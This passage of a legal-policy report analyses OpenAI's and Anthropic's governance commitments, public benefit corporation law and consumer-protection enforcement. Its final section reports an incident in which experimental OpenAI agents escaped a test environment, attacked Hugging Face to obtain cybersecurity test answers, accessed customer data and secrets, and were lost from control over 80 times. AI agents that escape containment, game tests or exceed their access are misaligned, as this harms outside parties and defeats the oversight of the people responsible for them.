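At first, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation announced Paul Christiano as the second on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before its one-year deadline for having two.

The California commitment requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" could mean already in office in October 2025, in which case someone would have had to leave the company's board. Delaware's summary requires only that two Foundation directors not serve on the company's board, so a new director clearly qualifies. The difference is unlikely to matter, because even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the California term.

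The requirement for two directors applies to the Foundation's board, and Kolter counts as one of them. Delaware Public Media (2025) instead reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the SSC.

Christiano also joined the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI might cause a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk enough. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His expertise should help the committee question what the company tells it.

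His appointment barely changes the balance of the board, though. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both in July 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The OpenAI Foundation emphasises that it controls the company and that the SSC belongs to its own board. Both descriptions are accurate. The Foundation can legally overrule the company, but only if directors who also sit on the company's board vote to do so.

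Some of the shared directors have ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. Vélez leads Nubank and Vince leads the bank BNY, both of which are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. These ties do not automatically break the agreement. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. D'Angelo's shares matter particularly because he was one of the SSC's first members, and a chip supplier gains when OpenAI expands quickly.

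Investors also have some power over the company's directors. The Foundation alone appoints them, but Not For Private Gain found that other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its original 26 per cent against a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to support it. Removal would therefore be difficult, and the Foundation would choose the replacement, but a director who often put the mission ahead of profit would know that investors could try to remove them.

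### Annual reports and meetings with the attorneys general

Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate its progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by September 2026, and expected the first soon because the recapitalisation had closed the previous October. The OpenAI Foundation's website listed no such report among its news items up to 21 September, and none appears to have followed by early December.

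If OpenAI has not published a report, it has probably missed its deadline. The agreement took effect on 27 October 2025, and "at least annually" most naturally means that the first report was due within a year. OpenAI could answer that the paragraph sets no date, and that a report covering 2026 can reasonably appear in early 2027. A judge would be more likely to order OpenAI to publish than to impose any serious consequence for a few months' delay.

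Paragraph 17 leaves the report's contents open, as it does the date. A report mostly about medical breakthroughs and user numbers would arguably demonstrate progress toward benefiting humanity. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the SSC delayed a release, how it learned of safety incidents and what staff it has, but the paragraph doesn't require OpenAI to include any of this.

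The attorneys general can learn more in private. Under paragraph 18, California's attorney general must be able to meet members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year and senior people from the company once a quarter. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she believed the agreed measures made safety "the first interest of these organizations", and that she would sue if necessary. The station reported that her office and California's would monitor OpenAI quarterly.

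Neither office has published what it learned at these meetings. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the right to regular meetings did not get him the detailed records he wanted after the attack.

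### Notice of major changes

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must tell California's attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially weakens its Class N shares in another way
- a move of either headquarters out of California

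The notice must contain all the material facts to count as filed. If the Foundation sent a complete notice at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it would count as filed on the next business day, usually Monday, and the 21 days would start then. If the notice left out the price of a proposed sale, the 21 days would not start. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

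Notice gives the attorney general three weeks to persuade the Foundation to drop a change or a judge to block it, but no power to veto it. Three weeks is enough time to ask for a temporary order, especially since the attorney general's office already knows the company, but it is little time to analyse the sale of a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Most safety decisions don't trigger the 21-day rule. OpenAI can release a model, rewrite its Preparedness Framework or close a safety team without giving notice under paragraph 19. A stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, would require notice only if it involved one of the four listed changes.

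Paragraph 11 separately requires the Foundation to give "advance notice" of material changes to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but sets no number of days. The contract on the SSC's approval right has even weaker protection, since OpenAI need only send amendments to the attorney general "promptly", which could be after they take effect.

### What makes the agreement enforceable

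A court would very probably enforce the California agreement. Some memoranda of understanding only record what the parties hope to do, but this one has the features of a binding contract. California agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in return for OpenAI's promises, and both signatories confirmed that they had authority to bind the parties they represented.

Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and both parties consent to its jurisdiction. OpenAI therefore could not argue that only a Delaware court can hear a claim against a Delaware charity. Under paragraph 27, the agreement continues indefinitely unless both parties agree in writing to end it. OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, even if its board changes or the terms become inconvenient after a stock market listing.

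Bonta also gave up very little. Paragraph 28 reserves all the attorney general's rights, so his office can bring a claim under charity law even if OpenAI has kept every term of the agreement. If OpenAI had hidden a material fact, his promise not to object would no longer hold and he could challenge the recapitalisation, though unwinding it now would be extremely disruptive.

The agreement is weaker than a court order. A company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt and face escalating fines. To enforce the agreement, the attorney general would first have to sue, prove a breach and ask for an order. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, and it would be hard to value the public's loss in money when, for example, a charity appoints a director late. The realistic remedy is an order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised. A future attorney general less interested in AI could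 also agree to end the agreement without asking a judge.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI Group is not a party to the agreement, which names only the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., now the Foundation. Many of the terms begin "The PBC will", but the charity that controls the company made the promises. The attorney general's simplest claim would therefore be against the Foundation, for failing to make its company comply. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company, signed for the Foundation, which illustrates how few separate staff the charity then had.

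The vaguer terms would be hard to enforce. Paragraph 12 requires OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI partial credit because it had added protections for young users, while plaintiffs and outside experts called those protections inadequate. But Paragraph 12 sets no standard of adequacy, so OpenAI could comply by continuing to take some measures.

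Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group after the Hugging Face attack, but he did so under California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than the 2025 agreement. Those laws apply directly to the company, and he asked for civil penalties, which the agreement does not provide. No court has yet interpreted any of the commitments.

### If the company overrode the committee

Suppose the SSC decides that OpenAI Group must not release a new model until engineers fix a flaw that lets it give useful instructions for making explosives, but the company releases the model two days later anyway.

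| Who could sue | Claim | Main evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation | The company broke the contract that gives the SSC its approval right | The contract, the SSC's decision and the release date | Most of the Foundation's directors also govern the company |
| A dissenting Foundation director | Breach of charitable trust, if the Foundation does nothing | Board papers that the director has already seen | A court may not apply California's rule on directors' lawsuits to a Delaware charity |
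| California's attorney general | The Foundation broke paragraphs 9 and 11, or its directors breached the charitable trust | The same documents, with subpoenas for emails and minutes | The company is not a party to the agreement |
| Delaware's attorney general | Directors breached their duties or ignored the mission-only rule | Records of why the directors allowed the release | Delaware judges give directors wide discretion |

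Some shareholders might also be able to sue under public benefit corporation law. Members of the public could not sue under the agreement, because paragraph 23 limits its terms to the two parties. They could only complain to an attorney general.

California's attorney general would have a strong case, mainly because the office would need to show only that the committee made a decision within its authority and the company disregarded it, not that the model was dangerous. The office should already have the contract, and most of the other evidence would be in the committee's minutes. The office could ask for a temporary order within days, naming the Foundation for breaking its promise and the company because it controls the model.

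OpenAI would have three plausible defences. First, it could say that the committee had only requested a delay, much as Kolter described earlier delays. The committee could make this defence much harder by recording each decision in writing and stating that it is a requirement. Second, OpenAI could say that the flaw was an ordinary product defect and not a "safety and security" issue, although that would be hard to argue for a flaw involving explosives. Third, it could say that the approval right, as the committee had exercised it before the recapitalisation, did not cover this kind of release. That defence would depend on the unpublished resolution of September 2024.

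Even a quick victory might come too late if the company had published the model's weights, because anyone could have copied them by Wednesday evening and a court order couldn't retrieve every copy. If people could use the model only through ChatGPT, the company could switch it off when the judge ordered it to.

The Foundation's board could vote to remove the company's directors, which would be faster than a lawsuit. But Kolter and Christiano have only two of the 11 votes, and the other nine belong to company directors, who would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves or one another. If they refused, the attorney general could cite the refusal as evidence that they had put the company ahead of the charity.

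It would be safer for a board that wanted the model released to give the attorney general notice and then vote to narrow the SSC's authority before the release. OpenAI would point out that paragraph 11 expressly allows for changes after notice. The attorney general could reply that the same paragraph promises that the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so the board may adjust that power but not abolish it. The wording supports the attorney general's reading better, but a judge could accept either.

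The attorney general would have a much weaker claim if the committee had approved the release. The company would have respected the approval right, so the attorney general would need evidence that members had considered investors' interests or had not taken reasonable care. An email in which a member worried about a funding round might be enough. If the minutes recorded a long discussion of risks and benefits to humanity, the claim would probably fail, even if the model later caused serious harm.

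## What public benefit corporation law adds

California and Delaware could negotiate with OpenAI over safety because a charity controls the company. Anthropic, which no charity controls, makes its promise to the public in its certificate of incorporation, and Delaware corporate law largely determines how enforceable that promise is. The same law governs OpenAI Group, which is also a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), though OpenAI's certificate changes the usual rule for safety decisions.

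Delaware's public benefit corporation law gives directors considerable freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but it lets very few people force them to.

### What a PBC must promise and report

Section 362 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a public benefit corporation to name one or more "specific public benefits" in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than the shareholders. An AI company could therefore name preventing AI accidents as its public benefit.

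Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states the company's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The word "responsible" comes closer to a promise of safety than OpenAI's stated aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But neither the word nor the public benefit corporation statute sets a level of acceptable risk.

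Section 365 requires the directors to balance the named benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. For an AI company, those people could include patients at a hospital that criminals attack using the company's model, even if the patients have never used the model themselves. The section does not rank these interests or assign them weights.

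Under section 366, the company must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years covering the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it could measure public benefit by the number of people using a free chatbot and leave out the results of safety tests. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

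The company does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, unless its certificate or bylaws require it. OpenAI promised California a public report every year, which is stricter on both timing and publicity.

### How the law protects directors' decisions

A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions that a board has properly discussed would fail that test.

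Suppose tests show that a new model gives hackers some useful help, and the company's safety staff are divided over whether to delay it for six weeks and lose $400 million in sales. If the directors study the results before voting, a shareholder who sues over their decision has almost no chance of winning, whether they voted to delay the model or release it.

A challenger would have a stronger case by showing that the directors never read the test results, or that one of them had a separate financial interest in the release. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director with $1 billion in shares could vote for a profitable release and still be "disinterested" under the statute.

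Directors who lose such a case may not have to pay anything. Delaware lets a company protect its directors from damages for careless decisions but not disloyal ones. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty for this purpose unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate says otherwise. In most cases, a successful plaintiff could get only an order changing what the company does.

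### Who can sue

Customers and the public cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A user harmed by Claude might have a product-liability or consumer-protection claim, but could not sue Anthropic's directors for giving too much weight to profit.

Under Section 367, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the duty. In a company whose shares do not trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

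For a listed company worth $1 trillion, a 2 per cent stake would be worth $20 billion, so the $2 million minimum applies instead. That is 0.0002 per cent of the company. The 2 per cent minimum applies only to listed companies worth less than $100 million.

A stock market listing therefore makes a lawsuit far easier to bring. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). Before the listing, shareholders would have needed 2 per cent of the company to sue. At that valuation, the stake would have been worth $30 billion, which only a few investors could have reached. Now a pension fund, a wealthy individual or a group of employees who pool their shares can qualify. OpenAI Group had not listed its shares by early December 2026. At its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion,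 its shareholders would have needed $10 billion in stock to sue.

An AI safety group could raise $2 million and buy enough Anthropic stock to meet the minimum, but it would still face the ordinary rules for shareholders who sue on a company's behalf. It must have owned shares when the board made the decision, so it could not buy stock after a reckless release and then sue over that release. It must also first ask the board to act or show why asking would be pointless.

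Section 367 makes no exception for public officials, so an attorney general who owns no shares appears unable to enforce the balancing duty directly. The Not For Private Gain campaign similarly wrote that, under OpenAI's original plan to end nonprofit control, only shareholders would have had recourse if the new company grossly disregarded its mission.

### What PBC status protects

The best argument for the PBC form is that it protects directors from shareholders who object to caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the form as freeing directors to pursue public goals even when that hurts sales.

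*eBay v. Newmark* (2010), decided three years before Delaware's PBC law took effect, shows why this might matter. The founders of craigslist, an ordinary corporation that ran a mostly free classified advertising website, had adopted a takeover defence to preserve its public-service culture. eBay, a minority shareholder, sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the defence, holding that the directors of a for-profit company could not use it to protect a mission at the expense of shareholder value.

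Judges have given directors little guidance on how to apply the balancing duty since the law took effect. The protection may also add less to everyday decisions than it seems to, because directors of an ordinary company can usually justify delaying a dangerous model on the grounds that an accident would lead to lawsuits and drive away customers. Judges rarely second-guess that kind of business reasoning.

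PBC status matters more when someone wants to buy the company. Once the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation decides to sell for cash, it generally has to seek the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told Ortutay that even directors who distrusted Elon Musk would have breached their duties by refusing his 2022 offer for Twitter, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company.

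The directors of an AI company organized as a PBC could accept a $50 billion bid over a $60 billion bid from a developer with a poor safety record because the lower bidder was more careful and its offer better served the company's stated public benefit. They would need to record their reasons, but the statute would protect their choice.

### Why it seldom compels directors to choose safety

The same deference protects a board that accepts the higher bid. The law lets directors weigh safety against profit but doesn't specify which takes priority. Only shareholders can sue over the board's choice, and most of them bought their shares to make money.

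Some shareholders have a reason to object to a reckless release. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies could lose more from a major cyberattack than it would gain from one AI company's sales. But to win in court, it would still have to show that the board was uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision no reasonable person would approve.

Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asked whether AI companies would reconsider their safeguards as they face more competition, including from Chinese open-source models with fewer restrictions. Publicly traded PBCs offer limited guidance. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic.

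Investors may take the duty more seriously than these weaknesses suggest they should. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said the duty could lead some investors to value Anthropic's shares less highly, and called the company's PBC status "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation". That comparison is doubtful, because OpenAI Group is also a PBC and its directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's.

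### OpenAI Group's departure from ordinary balancing

Before the recapitalisation, Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate changed the default rule. The certificate now changes that rule for safety and security decisions, in which directors may consider only the mission.

This mission-only clause protects cautious directors more than the statute does. If they delay a model on safety grounds and the share price falls, an investor cannot argue that they gave shareholders too little weight, because the clause forbids them to give shareholders any weight. The clause should also make a profit-driven release easier to challenge. An email showing that directors released a model early to reassure investors would be evidence of a violation under OpenAI's certificate, whereas under ordinary balancing it would prove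 only that they had considered a legitimate interest.

Three kinds of plaintiff could try to enforce the clause.

**The OpenAI Foundation.** The Foundation has the most power and can use much of it without going to court, because its Class N stock lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General's agreement also lists actions that the company cannot take without the Foundation's written approval:

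- amending its corporate governance guidelines or the article that states its mission
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating most other kinds of stock that can vote for directors
- changing its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

These vetoes protect the Foundation's control of the company, but none applies to the release of a model. The Foundation relies instead on its safety committee's separate right to approve releases. The Class N stock lets the Foundation punish directors who ignore the committee and block the company from rewriting the rules afterwards.

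The Foundation's directors could also use the stock to protect their own positions. Not For Private Gain warned that if most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove company directors would mostly strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft. The campaign cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a takeover by Musk.

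Other shareholders, such as investors, could argue that the directors had violated the certificate, which Delaware courts treat as a contract between a company and its shareholders. The 2 per cent minimum holding in section 367 might not apply, because it covers suits to enforce the balancing requirement, and the mission-only clause replaces balancing with a different rule. OpenAI would probably answer that the clause is a version of the balancing duty, so the minimum applies. The statute supports the investors' reading somewhat better, but few investors would want to bring a lawsuit that could delay the company's products.

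The attorneys general of California and Delaware can influence the company through their authority over the charity. They could act if the Foundation's directors appointed people who undermined the mission, failed to remove them, or allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would not need to rely on section 367, because they would be claiming that the charity's directors had breached their own duties. Anthropic has no comparable public enforcer.

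The mission-only clause does not cover all of OpenAI's promises. OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI, but Not For Private Gain found that the certificate does not incorporate this commitment. A shareholder therefore could not enforce it as a term of the certificate.

A stock market listing could also change who controls OpenAI. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing. The California agreement does not end them automatically if the company goes public, but new investors might press for changes, and the Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock.

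### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the enforcement problem by letting people with no financial interest in the company elect directors to its board. They do so through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share called Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes the trust as Anthropic's main innovation on the basic public benefit corporation form.

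The trust is one of several groups with special voting rights. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of stock that Anthropic created for its listing.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Together, 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
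| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Class T directors | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have stock called Class N, but OpenAI's carries control of the board, while Anthropic's carries almost no votes.

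Anthropic states in the filing that the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, but the trust does not choose all of them alone. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three more in a vote that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must consent before that director can join or leave, and the founders will probably control the committee. If the committee rejected every nominee, the trust would have chosen only half of the six sitting directors.

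This is weaker than what the trust had before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the certificate in force in October 2026 let the trust elect four of the seven directors, though one of those seats was vacant.

The trust cannot halt a release either. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives it no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. If Anthropic's directors approved a model that the trustees considered dangerous, they could advise against it and replace the directors they had elected, but Gadinis warned that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can order a model held back.

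The trustees' backgrounds may also affect how they use their influence. According to the filing, the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

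### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's independence also depends on who can change its terms. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust and its powers, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay from before the listing, quoted this passage and Anthropic's statement that such a change would not need the trustees' consent.

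The certificate of incorporation, however, seems to give shareholders no power to override the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version, concluded that the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it. loops also found no override power in the version from autumn 2026. The two accounts can both be right if the power is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

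After reading the October 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. This arrangement probably protects the trust better from outside investors who want faster profits, since ordinary buyers of the stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing. But the trust has less protection if the founders and employees decide that competition leaves no time for caution, which is when an independent check would matter most.

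The founders could eventually lose control, because their Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been in their holding company for 90 days straight. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Until then, if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share's votes split the same way as the public's.

Outsiders cannot enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust. According to the lawyers' account, Anthropic can, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

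### How easily a company can stop being a PBC

A company can also escape the balancing duty by giving up its PBC status. Musk's AI company, xAI, did this under a similar law in Nevada, where it had registered as a benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed it had dropped the status by May 2024. xAI did not announce the change, which it made in the same period that Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

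A PBC that becomes an ordinary company keeps all its money and technology, whereas charity law generally requires a charity that becomes a business to leave the value of its assets in the charitable sector.

Delaware has made it easier for companies to become PBCs and to give up that status. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC. The law at the time required the same vote to give up the status. The current statute has neither rule, so the ordinary procedure applies, in which the board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. The statute still prevents a nonprofit corporation from merging with a PBC, so OpenAI's charity could not have merged into its company.

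A company's certificate of incorporation can make it harder to give up public benefit status. At OpenAI Group, for example, the Foundation can veto changes to the mission article. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 per cent would be enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote, unless the certificate gives the trust or the employees a separate say. The board would have to propose the change first, so the trust's best chance of stopping it would be through the directors it had elected.

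## Safety statements as claims made to the public

xAI could stop being a benefit corporation, but no company can opt out of the law on misleading statements. If an AI developer tells customers that it tests its models in a sealed environment, it is making a factual claim, and regulators can act if the claim is false. The developer doesn't have to be a charity or have a stated mission. Google and Meta are subject to this law just as OpenAI and Anthropic are.

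A judge usually finds it easier to compare what a company said with what it did, as a deception case requires, than to decide what a charity's purpose requires. California's main law for deception cases is its Unfair Competition Law. The state can also use public nuisance law and SB 53, a 2025 AI safety statute, and the federal government can use the Federal Trade Commission Act.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

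Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the attorney general has to show only that it was likely to deceive the public, and not, as in an ordinary fraud case, that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the leading case on what companies say about their own operations. Nike had answered critics of its Asian factories with press releases and letters stating that the factories obeyed local laws on pay and safety. Marc Kasky sued Nike, alleging that these statements were false. Nike argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the statements because they were part of a public debate. California's supreme court ruled 4–3 that they were commercial speech, because Nike was telling potential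 customers facts about its business. States can ban misleading commercial speech. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

A laboratory's blog post about how it contains its test models is similar, because it describes the laboratory's operations to potential customers. An essay by the laboratory's chief executive on whether AI will end civilisation would have much more protection.

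A statement must also be specific enough to be false. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), a California court held that a satellite television company's promise of "crystal clear" pictures was only a boast, but let customers pursue a claim over its promise of 50 channels, which they could count. "We take safety seriously" is also a boast, whereas a court can check "We test every model without internet access" against network records.

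Promises about the future are harder to challenge, because a company does not deceive anyone just by changing its mind. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research would have been deceptive if OpenAI never intended to keep it or continued to advertise it after abandoning it.

A court can order the company to stop the practice and return money it obtained improperly. Public prosecutors can also ask for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The statute doesn't define a violation, so the total depends heavily on how the judge counts them. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

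Private plaintiffs cannot collect these penalties. Since 2004 they have also needed to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so Kasky could not bring his case today. Organisations can qualify more easily, because the state's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an association can sue if it spent staff time and other resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

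### Public nuisance

Sections 3479 and 3480 of the California Civil Code define a public nuisance as something that affects a considerable number of people at once by harming their health or interfering with their enjoyment of life or property. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Liability does not require a promise, so this law can apply to a laboratory that never mentions safety.

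Section 3494 lets an authorised public official act to end the nuisance. A private person can sue only over a special injury, meaning one different in kind from what the rest of the public suffers. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. The Civil Code's nuisance provisions set no fine.

*People v. ConAgra* (2017) shows how broadly courts can apply the law. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling against three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. An AI attack is harder to fit into this law because it ends, whereas lead paint stays on the wall. The state therefore has to persuade a judge that the laboratory's continuing tests are themselves a hazard.

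### The Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can enforce Section 5.

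The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, which typically lasts 20 years, and can then seek up to $53,088 (the 2025 rate) for each violation of that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order. First cases often involve far less money. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

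The FTC Act generally does not cover genuine charities, so the FTC could act much more easily against OpenAI Group or Anthropic than against the OpenAI Foundation.

### SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

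Under California's SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The state doesn't have to show that the breach hurt anyone, which makes SB 53 the most direct way to enforce a published safety policy.

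However, the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework is harder to break, so the penalty gives companies a reason to avoid precise commitments.

An early complaint shows how much the wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

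The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for the largest laboratories. It is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026. The attorney general could probably get a more useful remedy by treating a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law and asking for an injunction.

### The Hugging Face attack and the first investigations

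In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents inside an isolated test environment. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

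Several states responded before California acted publicly. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena over what his office called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

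Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with several assurances:

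- It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in environments strong enough to stop them causing damage outside.
- It kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

The claim of constant oversight looks the easiest to disprove. If OpenAI told the public that it was always watching these tests, it will struggle to explain why the victim had to tell it about the attack. Bonta also alleges that for weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The claim about "appropriate" safeguards is harder to disprove because it is closer to an opinion.

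Bonta also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them. This is not necessarily careless, because a laboratory cannot find out how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. But removing safeguards makes the strength of the test environment much more important, so any false claim about that environment is more serious.

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reported. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other agents reached employee records at outside organisations, including birth dates and addresses.

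A company has no general duty to publish every failed test, so the gap between 80 and 27 does not by itself prove deception. The gap would matter more if OpenAI had implied that its list was complete, or had described its controls as reliable while knowing how often they failed.

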